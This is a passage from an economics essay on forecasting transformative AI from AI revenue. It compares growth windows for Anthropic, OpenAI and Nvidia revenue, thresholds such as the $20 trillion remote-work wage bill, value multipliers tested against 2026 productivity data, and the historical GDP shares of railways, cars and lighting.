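Nvidia's revenue measures investment in AI rather than use of it. Cloud companies buy chips because they expect future demand, and they can be wrong. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, DeLong contrasts the $30 billion that users spent on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 with about $100 billion spent on the build-out. Nvidia's sales could keep rising for a while even if few people used the new data centers, or fall while AI use grew if cloud companies had already bought enough chips.

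Nvidia's revenue also overlaps with the other series, because AI users eventually pay for the chips through the price of AI services. Adding it to the labs' revenue would count that money twice. It also excludes sales of chips from other suppliers. Google trains and runs models on chips it designs itself, and Ehsan reports that Anthropic has committed to using up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. If AI companies switched to these alternatives, Nvidia's revenue growth would slow even if the AI industry kept growing at the same rate.

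Revenue also depends on prices. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its products. Stronger competition could force it to charge less, which would reduce its revenue even if it sold the same amount of computing.

Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, up 12% from the latest quarter. But next quarter has an extra week, so sales per week would rise only about 4%, after growing 20% in the latest quarter. This may not be a real slowdown, because companies often forecast cautiously and Nvidia's forecast assumes no sales of data center computing chips to China.

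### The choice of window

A forecaster who has settled on a series still has to decide which stretch of it to use. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September, and it reached $81 billion a month later. To convert growth over two months into a yearly pace, one raises it to the sixth power, and for one month the power is 12:

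July to September: (71 / 65)⁶ = 1.7× a year

October: (81 / 71)¹² = 4.9× a year

If revenue grows 1.7× a year, going from $130 billion to $20 trillion takes 9.5 years, until spring 2036. At 4.9× a year, it takes about 3.2 years, until early 2030, so one more month of data has moved the forecast by six years.

Rounding alone can have a large effect over such short periods. The first calculation gives 8.1 years if the July figure was really $64 billion, and 11.5 years if it was $66 billion. An error of $1 billion in the starting figure would hardly matter, but here the error changes the growth rate, which the calculation compounds every two months.

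Anthropic's run rate is also volatile. Usage fees made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The company annualizes these fees from just 28 days of revenue, so holidays can affect the result. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, and thinks Anthropic's models fell behind OpenAI's for a time.

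Combining the labs' revenue makes the forecast much steadier. OpenAI's run rate rose from a little over $40 billion in August to almost $50 billion in September, then stayed there through October. Adding Anthropic's figures gives totals of about $105 billion, $121 billion and $131 billion for the three months. The combined pace was 2.3× a year up to September and 2.6× in October. These rates give forecasts of 5.9 and 5.3 years, a difference of only about seven months. OpenAI's figures are approximate, but much of the sudden change in Anthropic's growth seems to have come from the two labs taking turns growing faster.

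Quarterly revenue is steadier than a monthly run rate, though it can still mislead. The table below shows Anthropic's quarterly revenue since the start of 2025. It combines the figures above with those from Sacra and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
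|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue growth rate had fallen for two quarters in a row. Extrapolating the latest quarterly rate, 48%, would have predicted revenue of about $6.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, well under half the actual figure. Six months later, the same method would have predicted $28 billion for that quarter, which was far too high.

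Long windows have the opposite problem, because they can include growth from conditions that no longer apply. Epoch AI tested whether one growth rate or two better described OpenAI's revenue between March 2023 and August 2025, and two fit better even after a penalty for the added complexity. Revenue grew at an annual rate of 13.8× in the period soon after ChatGPT's launch, until the end of 2023, and 3.2× after that. Extending the first rate from $2 billion at the end of 2023 would have given nearly $130 billion by August 2025, ten times the actual $13 billion.

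The second rate predicted OpenAI's revenue well for another year. It implied about $42 billion for August 2026, when OpenAI had a little over $40 billion. For the end of November it implied $61 billion, but OpenAI had about $50 billion.

A one-year window is a reasonable compromise. It covers every season once and smooths out individual model releases, but it reacts slowly when growth changes. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 5.5 times its level a year earlier. Most of that growth came before August, so extrapolating from the full year gives a much earlier forecast date than extrapolating from the latest three months.

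### One threshold, several dates

The table below extends each series to $20 trillion at its own growth rate. This threshold is less suitable for Nvidia, because chips are only part of the cost of AI services. If customers paid $20 trillion a year for AI, Nvidia would probably earn much less than that.

| Revenue series | Starting figure | Growth window | Growth per year | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
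|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 12.3× | 2.2 | Early 2029 |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | End of July to October 2026 | 2.4× | 6.3 | Early 2033 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | End of 2023 to August 2025 | 3.2× | 5.2 | Early 2032 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | September to November 2026 | No growth | Never | Never |
| Both labs | $130 billion | Start of 2024 to October 2026 | 4.3× | 3.5 | Spring 2030 |
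| Both labs | $130 billion | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 5.5× | 3.0 | Autumn 2029 |
| Both labs | $130 billion | August to October 2026 | 2.4× | 5.8 | Mid-2032 |
| Whole industry | $175 billion in June 2026 | Year to mid-2026 | 3.3× | 4.0 | Mid-2030 |
| Nvidia | $463 billion | Year to October 2026 | 2.0× | 5.3 | Early 2032 |

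## What level of AI revenue would indicate transformative AI

The $20 trillion threshold assumes that AI companies collect as much for remote work as people now earn from it. Greenblatt considered the same milestone but assumed that AI companies collect only a tenth of the value, which gives a threshold of $2 trillion. If revenue triples every year, it reaches $2 trillion about two years before $20 trillion. Most proposed thresholds depend on an assumption about the share of value that AI companies collect, and US productivity figures for 2026 cast some doubt on Greenblatt's.

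### The wage bill for remote work

Erdil's estimate for Epoch AI uses a 60% share of GDP for workers and a 46% share of wages for jobs that people can do from home, which makes remote work 27.6% of US GDP. Erdil valued this work at $7.4 trillion, which implies a GDP of about $27 trillion. With GDP now at roughly $30 trillion, the same shares give $8.3 trillion.

The 46% comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), a study prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman used surveys of working conditions to classify US occupations. They ruled out working from home if, for example, an occupation required working outdoors every day, or if operating vehicles or machinery was very important to it. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages.

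Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound because they ruled out only jobs with clear obstacles. For example, their method counts 98% of teachers as able to work from home. Reclassifying the teachers would lower the share of jobs by about six percentage points. They also classified occupations using their own judgment, which gave a wage share of 42%. Using that figure in Erdil's calculation lowers the threshold to about $18 trillion and makes the crossing one month earlier.

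The worldwide estimate is rougher than the US one, because Erdil cuts it from $30 trillion to $20 trillion without a detailed calculation. A cut is justified, since fewer than 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey pass Dingel and Neiman's test, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Potlogea and Ho (2025) estimate in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year in total, so Erdil's threshold implies that 40% of this pay goes to remote work. If the true share is 30%, the threshold falls to $15 trillion and revenue crosses it three months earlier.

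A more serious problem is that the test measures whether people can do a job from home, not whether AI can do it. Only 5% of jobs for doctors, nurses and similar health workers pass, although AI could take over much of their paperwork. Dingel and Neiman also warn that remote jobs and other jobs probably depend on each other. Even if AI did all of architects' drawing, there would not be many more buildings without more builders. Automating remote work could therefore raise output by either more or less than the current wage bill for that work.

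### Thresholds based on GDP

Greenblatt's $600 billion threshold corresponds to a 20% rise in US GDP, assuming a value multiplier of 10. For comparison, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones et al., 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, models how much larger US GDP would be in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The increase is 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one. The paper assigns no probabilities to these scenarios.

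A 20% rise falls between the substantial and extreme scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows 15% a year. That is far faster than the US economy has grown in modern times, but only half the 30% growth that some forecasters require for transformative AI. Revenue might therefore cross Greenblatt's threshold a year or more before growth reached 30%.

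Forecasters choose the threshold of gross world product, about $100 trillion, without a comparable derivation, because an industry that size could hardly exist in an otherwise ordinary economy. This threshold is probably too high. If AI took over every job in the world, including the physical ones, and charged what workers earn now, it would collect about $50 trillion. The other $50 trillion would have to come from economic growth or from income that now goes to the owners of land, buildings and machines.

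Economic growth might also take off long before AI can do every job. In the model that Potlogea and Ho describe, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70% of them. When they add several obstacles, such as workers being unable to move into new tasks, the model still gives 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks. They don't trust the model's dates, and call its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. But if the general pattern is right, a revenue threshold of $50 trillion or $100 trillion would give a date well after the transformation had begun.

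### The revenue of a single company

Larsen's range of $100 billion to $10 trillion is for the leading AI company alone. One critic considers the bottom of the range far too low, since Walmart's annual revenue is about $700 billion and Toyota's is about $330 billion, and neither is close to building AGI. The critic would start at $1 trillion or higher. Starting at $1 trillion would delay the early end of Larsen's forecast by a year if revenue grows 10× per year, or by about two years if it grows 3× per year.

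One reply to this criticism was that Walmart mostly sells things people would otherwise buy elsewhere. If its revenue doubled, other shops would lose customers, and total consumption would barely change. But AI companies may be selling something new. This reply is partly persuasive, but AI companies also take business from software vendors and outsourcing firms, and they don't separate the two kinds of sales in their accounts.

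Anthropic may pass $100 billion in revenue within months. Larsen did not base that figure on what AI can do, so passing it would not be a sign that AGI had arrived.

### How a dollar of revenue affects GDP

In the earlier example, a law firm pays $200 for an AI service and saves $2,000 of staff time. If the staff use that time to provide another $2,000 of legal services, the firm's value added rises by $1,800, which is the extra sales minus the $200 fee. The AI company and its suppliers add the other $200. GDP therefore rises by $2,000, or ten times the AI company's revenue, which matches Greenblatt's multiplier.

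Suppose the firm lays off the staff instead, and they don't find other work. The firm still sells the same services. Its value added falls by $200, the AI company and its suppliers gain $200, and GDP does not change. GDP also does not change if the firm cancels a $200 subscription to a legal database and spends the money on an AI service that is no better. In both cases the AI company reports $200 of revenue and the multiplier is zero.

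GDP can fall even when AI makes people better off. A family that pays $20 for a chatbot instead of $300 for an accountant spends $280 less. If it doesn't spend the savings and the accountant finds no other clients, GDP falls. Korinek and colleagues leave household uses of AI out of their model, noting that GDP largely excludes them.

The value multiplier is an average over all these cases, so it can change as AI spreads. It might fall if the first customers had the most to gain, or rise if competition made AI cheaper while customers kept getting the same benefit. But it cannot stay at 10 indefinitely. If AI revenue reached $100 trillion with a multiplier of 10, AI would be adding $1,000 trillion to an economy that now produces little more than $100 trillion.

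### Checking the multiplier against 2026 data

If half of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate of about $130 billion comes from the US, as Greenblatt assumed, their US revenue is about $65 billion. With a multiplier of 10, AI would be adding $650 billion a year to the US economy, or about 2.2% of GDP. That would already exceed the 1.6% in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030.

The US share may well be higher than half. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the US, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If two thirds of both companies' revenue comes from the US, the implied effect is 2.9% of GDP.

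Nobody can check these levels directly, because we can't observe the US economy without AI. Growth over the past year is easier to test. The two companies' quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, rose from about $20 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Half of the $88 billion increase is $44 billion, and 10 times that is $440 billion, so AI should have raised US GDP by about 1.5% within a year.

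The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour grew 2.1% over the same period. If AI contributed 1.5 points of that, all other sources of productivity growth, such as better equipment and management, contributed only 0.6 points. If AI's benefits went mainly to nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, AI alone would have raised their productivity by about 2%, leaving almost nothing for the other sources.

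Comparison with the previous year makes a multiplier of 10 look even less likely. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the companies' annualized revenue rose by only about $15 billion, so the same calculation gives AI a contribution of about a quarter of a percentage point. If the multiplier were 10, AI's contribution should have risen by more than a full point between that year and the next. But productivity growth, at 2.1%, is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

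The table repeats the calculation for other multipliers, with half of AI revenue coming from the US.

| Value multiplier | AI's effect on US GDP now | Growth from AI over the past year | US revenue needed to add a fifth to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.15 points | $6 trillion |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.4 points | $2 trillion |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.7 points | $1.2 trillion |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.5 points | $600 billion |

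The productivity figures are consistent with a multiplier of 1 or 3, since other changes could easily mask a contribution of less than half a percentage point. A multiplier of 5 fits less well, and 10 fits only if other sources of growth weakened a great deal just as AI revenue began to grow rapidly.

That could have happened, because productivity figures are noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a rate for the latest quarter well above the rate for the whole year. The official release behind the figure gives no causes, though a forecaster who looked only at that quarter might conclude that AI had started to lift productivity. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of just 0.3%.

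The benefits may also arrive later than the payments. A business that signs up for an AI service pays at once, but its employees may need months to learn to use it well. When revenue grows fivefold in a year, most spending comes from customers who have only recently started or expanded their use. A multiplier that eventually reaches 10 could therefore look like 3 for as long as growth stays this fast.

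Strong GDP growth would not be enough to show that the value multiplier is high. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 3.4% in the first estimate, and attributes much of the acceleration to investment. Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anyone later benefits from the AI that runs in it. The value multiplier is supposed to measure the benefits from using AI, so a construction boom is weak evidence of its size.

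### Trillions in revenue without a transformation

If the multiplier is low, AI companies could become enormous without changing the economy very much. With a multiplier of 1, Greenblatt's $600 billion in US revenue would add 2% to GDP, close to Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. Revenue of $2 trillion would add less than 7%, still short of their substantial scenario.

High AI revenue without transformation becomes harder to imagine as the threshold rises. AI companies could earn hundreds of billions of dollars by replacing software, outsourcing and other services that businesses already buy. To earn $20 trillion worldwide, they would have to replace a large part of what employers pay their own staff. Even if AI did that work no better than people and the multiplier was zero, tens or hundreds of millions of people would need other jobs. GDP might barely move at first, but most people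 would say the economy had changed. Reaching $20 trillion would therefore be a good sign of transformation, though revenue may never get that high.

### A transformation with little revenue

AI revenue might never reach such a level, even if AI becomes transformative, because AI could do the work too cheaply. Epoch AI notes that computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people. Businesses now do vastly more arithmetic than they did when clerks did it by hand, but they don't pay billions of times what they paid the clerks.

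Korinek and colleagues' model includes a formula for how spending responds when a task becomes cheaper:

share of spending = original share × (cost of the task / average cost of all tasks)^(1 − σ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch toward whatever has become cheaper. If σ is below 1, buyers use more of the cheaper task but not enough to make up for the lower price, so its share of spending falls. If σ is above 1, they buy enough more that its share rises. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays the same.

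Remote work currently accounts for about 20% of world output, based on Erdil's estimate of $20 trillion in an economy of roughly $100 trillion. The table shows the formula's results if AI makes remote work cheaper while the cost of other work stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Share of spending if remote work costs a tenth as much | Share if it costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.4% |
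| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 71% |

Korinek and colleagues set σ to 0.5. A hundredfold fall in cost would then reduce spending on remote work to about $2.4 trillion in an economy of today's size, which happens to be close to Greenblatt's $2 trillion. Erdil's $20 trillion is right if AI companies can charge as much as workers do, or if σ is 1. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of σ lie on both sides of 1, so forecasters cannot yet tell from economic research whether cheaper AI would reduce this revenue or increase it.

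The formula also assumes that competition pushes prices down to costs. A company with a large lead over its rivals could charge more. Otherwise customers may get most of the benefit, as has happened before. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points to the railroads of the late 19th century and the computer systems of the dot-com boom, which raised productivity in the long run even though many investors lost their money.

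Erdil gives a reason to expect smaller price cuts, at least at first. AI's advantage over people shrinks as it takes on harder work. In 2025 Erdil estimated that computers were about 1,000 times faster than people at translation but less than 10 times faster at multi-step tasks, such as researching and writing a report. AI might therefore cost nearly as much as people for the last remote jobs it learns to do. In that case, revenue would be close to the wage bill when AI could first do all remote work, and could fall later as AI got cheaper.

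Revenue could also stay low if an AI company kept its best model for itself. If the company used the model to design drugs or write software to sell, its revenue would include those sales, but a forecaster who counted only sales of AI services would miss them. If it used the model only for research, there would be no sales. An AI could pass Larsen's test for AGI, which depends on how much AI research would suffer without it, even if its developer were the only user.

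How much this matters depends on whether automated research can advance far ahead of the rest of the economy. Erdil doubts it can, because researchers do many messy tasks besides writing code, and AI research also needs real-world data and computing power for experiments. On his view, AI automates much of the economy before progress speeds up greatly, so revenue would rise early enough to serve as a warning. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's acceleration of research raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Kokotajlo thinks a rapid feedback loop in AI software is more likely than not. If he is right, any revenue threshold in the trillions may be reached too late to be useful.

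### How much the choice of threshold matters

The next table converts the industry-wide thresholds to worldwide revenue and shows how long Anthropic and OpenAI would take to reach each one, starting from $130 billion. Greenblatt's $600 billion covers only the US, so it becomes $1.2 trillion.

| What the threshold represents | Worldwide revenue | Years at 3× | Years at 2× | Years at 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
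| A fifth of US GDP, multiplier of 10 | $1.2 trillion | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| All remote work, at a tenth of its value | $2 trillion | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| All remote work, at current wages | $20 trillion | 4.6 | 7.3 | 12.4 |
| All work, at current wages | $50 trillion | 5.4 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| Gross world product | $100 trillion | 6.0 | 9.6 | 16.4 |

If AI revenue keeps tripling every year, two forecasters whose revenue thresholds for transformative AI differ by a factor of 100 will disagree by only 4.2 years about when it arrives. The gap grows to 6.6 years if revenue grows 2× a year, 11.4 years at 1.5×, and 25 years at 1.2×. Forecasters who expect rapid growth therefore don't need a precise threshold, but for those who expect a slowdown, the threshold may matter as much as the growth rate.

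The thresholds also rise each year with wages and GDP, partly through inflation, and this causes a longer delay when revenue grows slowly. US GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026. If the $20 trillion wage bill grew that fast, revenue that tripled every year would reach it three months later than the table shows, and revenue that grew 1.5× a year would reach it about two years later.

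## What share of the economy earlier technologies reached

Forecasters' revenue thresholds range from about 1% of world output to all of it. Earlier general-purpose technologies (those used across most of the economy) stayed near the bottom of that range. The large US railways took in about 8% of GDP shortly before the First World War, and US households have spent around 3% of GDP on cars. Only computing, software, telecoms and the internet combined exceed 10%. One view is that AI revenue will also level off at a few percent of GDP, however much AI changes the economy. The opposing view is that earlier technologies are the wrong comparison, because AI can replace workers, whose pay makes up more than half of national income.

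### How large earlier technologies became

AI revenue measures sales, so the fairest comparison is with the sales of earlier industries. Official statistics often give value added instead, which is smaller. *New and Revised Statistics of the U.S. Digital Economy, 2005–2021* (Highfill and Surfield, 2022) puts the US digital economy's 2021 gross output, which is roughly its sales, at $3.70 trillion, or 16% of GDP, and its value added at $2.41 trillion, or 10.3% of GDP.

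Railways were probably the largest single technology before computing. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* gives the operating revenue of the largest railways as $6.12 billion in 1925, up 91.6% from 1913–14, which implies about $3.2 billion in the earlier year. US GDP grew from roughly $38 billion to $91 billion over the same period, so the railways' revenue fell from about 8% of GDP to 7%. Their value added was lower, because they spent part of this revenue on coal and materials. By 1997, the industry's value added was $20 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series for rail transportation.

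The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* series begins in 1929, when households spent $3.3 billion on vehicles and parts and GDP was about $105 billion. A later series from the bureau, which leaves out parts, shows $592 billion in 2021.

Spending on fuel and electricity is easiest to estimate from quantities and prices. In 2024 Americans used nearly 140 billion gallons of gasoline at about $3.40 a gallon, and about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity at about 13 cents each. Fuel is a larger share of the economy when oil is expensive.

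| Technology | Measure | Year | Amount | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Sales of the largest companies | 1913–14 | $3.2 billion | About 8% | *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* |
| Railways | Sales of the largest companies | 1925 | $6.1 billion | About 7% | *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* |
| Railways | Value added | 1997 | $20 billion | 0.2% | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
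| Cars and parts | Household spending | 1929 | $3.3 billion | 3.2% | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Cars | Household spending | 2021 | $592 billion | 2.5% | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Gasoline | Sales | 2024 | About $470 billion | 1.6% | Quantity times price |
| Electricity | Sales | 2024 | About $520 billion | 1.8% | Quantity times price |
| Computing, software, telecoms and internet | Value added | 2021 | $2.41 trillion | 10.3% | Highfill and Surfield |
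| Computing, software, telecoms and internet | Sales | 2021 | $3.70 trillion | 16% | Highfill and Surfield |

The 10.3% figure for 2021 depends heavily on what counts as digital, since it includes online retailing as well as technology companies. The Benton Institute's *Digital Economy Accounted for 6.9 Percent of GDP in 2017* (2019) reports an earlier official estimate that used a narrower definition, so the gap of more than three percentage points between the two figures overstates growth over those four years. On a more consistent basis, ITIF's *Digital Economy Accounted for 9.6 Percent of GDP in 2019* (2022) gives a rise from 7.8% in 2005, less than two points in 14 years.

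These figures exclude investment, such as a railway's spending on new track. A shop's purchase of a delivery truck is also investment, so household spending understates the total market for vehicles. Investment can far exceed what users pay. In early 2026, the AI build-out cost about three times what users were spending on generative AI, so comparing data center construction with railway sales would make AI look much bigger than it is.

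These technologies also took decades to reach their shares. US railways took more than 80 years to reach 8% of GDP, cars took more than 30 to reach 3%, and the digital economy passed 10% about 70 years after companies began selling computers. You and Bye report that Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue reached an annual pace of $105 billion in August 2026. If it kept tripling each year, it would reach 8% of today's world output in the summer of 2030, less than eight years after ChatGPT's release.

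### Why a technology's own sales stay small

Much of the spending that a new technology leads to goes to other industries. Bresnahan and Gordon's *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (1996) uses the car as an example. Cars were of limited use without gasoline, service stations and roads, and people got the most from them once there were suburbs and supermarkets. Carmakers collected only the price of the car. Adjusted for quality and inflation, that price fell by about 5% a year between 1906 and 1940, according to estimates that Bresnahan and Gordon summarize.

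Air conditioning had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Its inventor received the basic patent in 1906, movie theaters began installing it in 1922, and room units reached the mass market in the early 1950s. Air conditioning helped wages and productivity in the American South catch up with those in the North. The extra output came from southern factories and offices, so it did not count as revenue for air conditioner makers.

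If AI follows this pattern, a hospital might spend far more on retraining staff and rebuilding its records than on AI itself, and most of the benefit might go to its patients. That would be consistent with a high value multiplier, but the benefit would arrive only after the hospital had made those changes. Bresnahan and Gordon note that businesses may adopt an invention much more slowly than inventors improve it, because the businesses have to create whatever the invention needs to work well.

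### How falling prices change a technology's share

Falling prices can either shrink or enlarge a technology's share of spending. When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and the total they spend depends on how much more. For a small sector, a simple rule gives the result:

new share / old share = (new price / old price)^(1 − σ)

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution from Korinek and colleagues' model. The quantity people buy is proportional to price to the power −σ. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price to the power 1 − σ.

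Suppose the price falls tenfold. If σ is 0.5, people buy 3.2 times as much at a tenth of the price, so the sector's share falls to 0.32 of what it was. If σ is 1.5, they buy 32 times as much, and the share rises 3.2-fold. A sector that began at 2% of spending would end up at 0.6% in the first case and a little over 6% in the second.

The rule works only for small sectors because it leaves out the sector's effect on the average price of everything. For a sector that starts at 20% of spending, the rule gives 63% when σ is 1.5, but the full formula gives 44%.

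### The price of light

Artificial light is a good test because candles and bulbs can be compared in the same standard unit of light output, the lumen. A candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt bulb about 700. One such bulb, lit for four hours every evening, therefore provides about a million lumen-hours in a year.

*Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) compared two measures of the price of light. A conventional price index tracks the prices of what people buy to make light, such as candles, kerosene and electricity. This measure rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017). Nordhaus also calculated the price of the light itself, which fell about 300-fold because each new kind of lamp produced much more light from its fuel. The conventional index therefore overstated the rise in prices, and understated the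 growth in the output of light, by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

*Understanding Economic Growth* (Equitable Growth, 2014) quotes Nordhaus's estimates of how long people had to work to buy as much light as a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. A Babylonian had to work 41 hours, an American colonist at the time of the Revolution about five hours, and an American in 1992 less than a second.

Spending on light depends on how much people used as well as on its price. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated use in Britain. The last column shows the share of income spent on light, calculated by multiplying their price by use per person and dividing by income. All amounts are in pounds at 2000 prices.

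| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Income per person | Share spent on light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £1,750 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £1,500 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £3,200 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £5,400 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £17,000 | 0.2% |

Over two centuries the price of light fell 3,200-fold and use per person rose nearly 12,000-fold, but people did not spend much more than 2% of their income on it in any of these years. That share rose in the first half of the 19th century and fell throughout the 20th.

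The share rule roughly reproduces both movements. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity of demand, which is close to σ for a sector this small, averaged about 1.4 in the 19th century. The price fell 32-fold, so the rule predicts a fourfold rise in light's share, from 0.5% to 2%. In the 20th century the elasticity averaged about 0.6 and the price fell 100-fold, so the rule predicts a fall from 2% to 0.3%. This is weaker support than it looks, because the elasticities come from the same data and incomes were changing too.

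Fouquet and Pearson suggest a reason for the change. A little more light is not worth much in a dark house, but once there is enough to work, study or socialize by, people find many new uses for it. Gas and kerosene brought British households to that point in the second half of the 19th century. Once people had most of the light they wanted, further price cuts mainly saved them money.

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008) reach a different conclusion from similar evidence in *The World's Appetite for Light*. They find that people have spent about 0.72% of GDP on light across three centuries and six continents, which would mean an elasticity close to 1. But their data cover a 230,000-fold range of light use, so a fivefold change in the share is hard to see. Their figures for Britain imply a share of about 2% in 1900 and 0.3% in 2000, consistent with the later decline. For 1800 they imply 1.7% instead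 of 0.5%, so the earlier rise is much less certain.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people gained. In 2000 the average person in Britain spent £32.50 on light. At the 1800 price, the same amount of light would have cost £104,000, six times the average income. Nobody would have bought that much at that price, so the difference overstates the benefit. The saving on the small amount of light that people bought in 1800 is less than £9, which understates it. The true benefit is between these figures, and hardly any of it was revenue for the lighting industry.

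Nordhaus extended the argument to the whole economy and estimated that real wages might have risen 40-fold or even 190-fold since 1800, compared with the official 13-fold. The economist Charles Hulten objected that the higher estimate would put the average American's income in 1800 at about $90 a year in 1991 dollars, which is hard to believe. Even so, official GDP could miss part of a transformation, especially if AI provided services that people could never buy before.

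### Does history set a ceiling for AI?

A forecaster guided by the historical shares might expect AI revenue to level off at 3% to 8% of world output, which is $3 trillion to $8 trillion today. If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass $3 trillion in late summer 2029 and $8 trillion a year later. It could therefore stay within that range only if growth slowed sharply before the end of the decade.

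A ceiling of 8% would not rule out a transformation, because the thresholds based on Greenblatt's value multiplier of 10 are only 1% to 2% of world output. But it would prevent revenue from ever reaching the $20 trillion wage-bill threshold.

AI revenue could stay below this ceiling for either of two reasons. AI might remain a tool that people work with, in which case wages would still be most of the cost of legal advice or software. Or AI might do the work alone, but competition would push its price close to the cost of computing, and customers would not increase their use enough to make up for the lower price. Something similar happened with household work, where washing machines saved families many hours of labor but families paid only for the machines.

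The main weakness of this argument is that it rests on a few technologies, and their shares depend on how broadly they are defined. For example, lighting takes 0.2% of income, while the digital economy makes up more than 10% of GDP. Also, no earlier technology could do most kinds of work. Tractors could replace farm workers, but they couldn't do the factory and office jobs that those workers or their children took. People kept moving to work that machines could not do, and labor still receives around 60% of US GDP.

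An AI that could do nearly any job would leave workers with fewer other jobs to move into. Its makers would be competing for the roughly $50 trillion the world pays in wages each year, so a few percent of GDP would be far too low a ceiling on their revenue. Earlier technologies saturated their markets, but You and Bye consider it a real possibility that AI will automate the whole economy.

AI revenue can approach the wage bill only if AI does whole jobs reliably, including the parts that are hard to specify in advance. AI companies also have to keep charging a large fraction of what workers earn, or sell enough extra work to keep total spending up as prices fall.

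A technology can completely replace its predecessor without earning as much revenue. Electric light replaced gas and kerosene lighting in Britain, yet the share of income spent on light fell by about 90% during the 20th century. Similarly, if AI took over all remote work and made it ten times cheaper, spending on it would fall to 7% of world output with a σ of 0.5, which is within the range that earlier technologies reached.

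How easily AI can replace a worker is a separate question from how much more of the work people would buy if it were cheaper. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied the first question and found that explosive growth depends on how well information technology can substitute for labor and other conventional inputs. One simulation, described in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, sets the elasticity between labor and information capital at 1.25 and improves capital by 10% a year. Economic growth then accelerates and capital takes a rising share of income, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

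Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data at the time contradicted four. In 2015, that was reasonable evidence against an imminent takeoff, but it came years before AI could write software or legal briefs. Repeating the tests now might be inconclusive too, because AI revenue is still only about a thousandth of world output.

An earlier sign would be the change in total spending on a kind of work, including both wages and AI fees, once AI does most of it. Suppose companies now spend $100 billion a year on some type of programming. If they later spend $150 billion because they order far more code when it is cheaper, the wage bill was too low an estimate of AI revenue. If they spend $30 billion and get all the code they want, programming has followed the same pattern as light in the 20th century.

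## How fast-growing companies and industries have slowed

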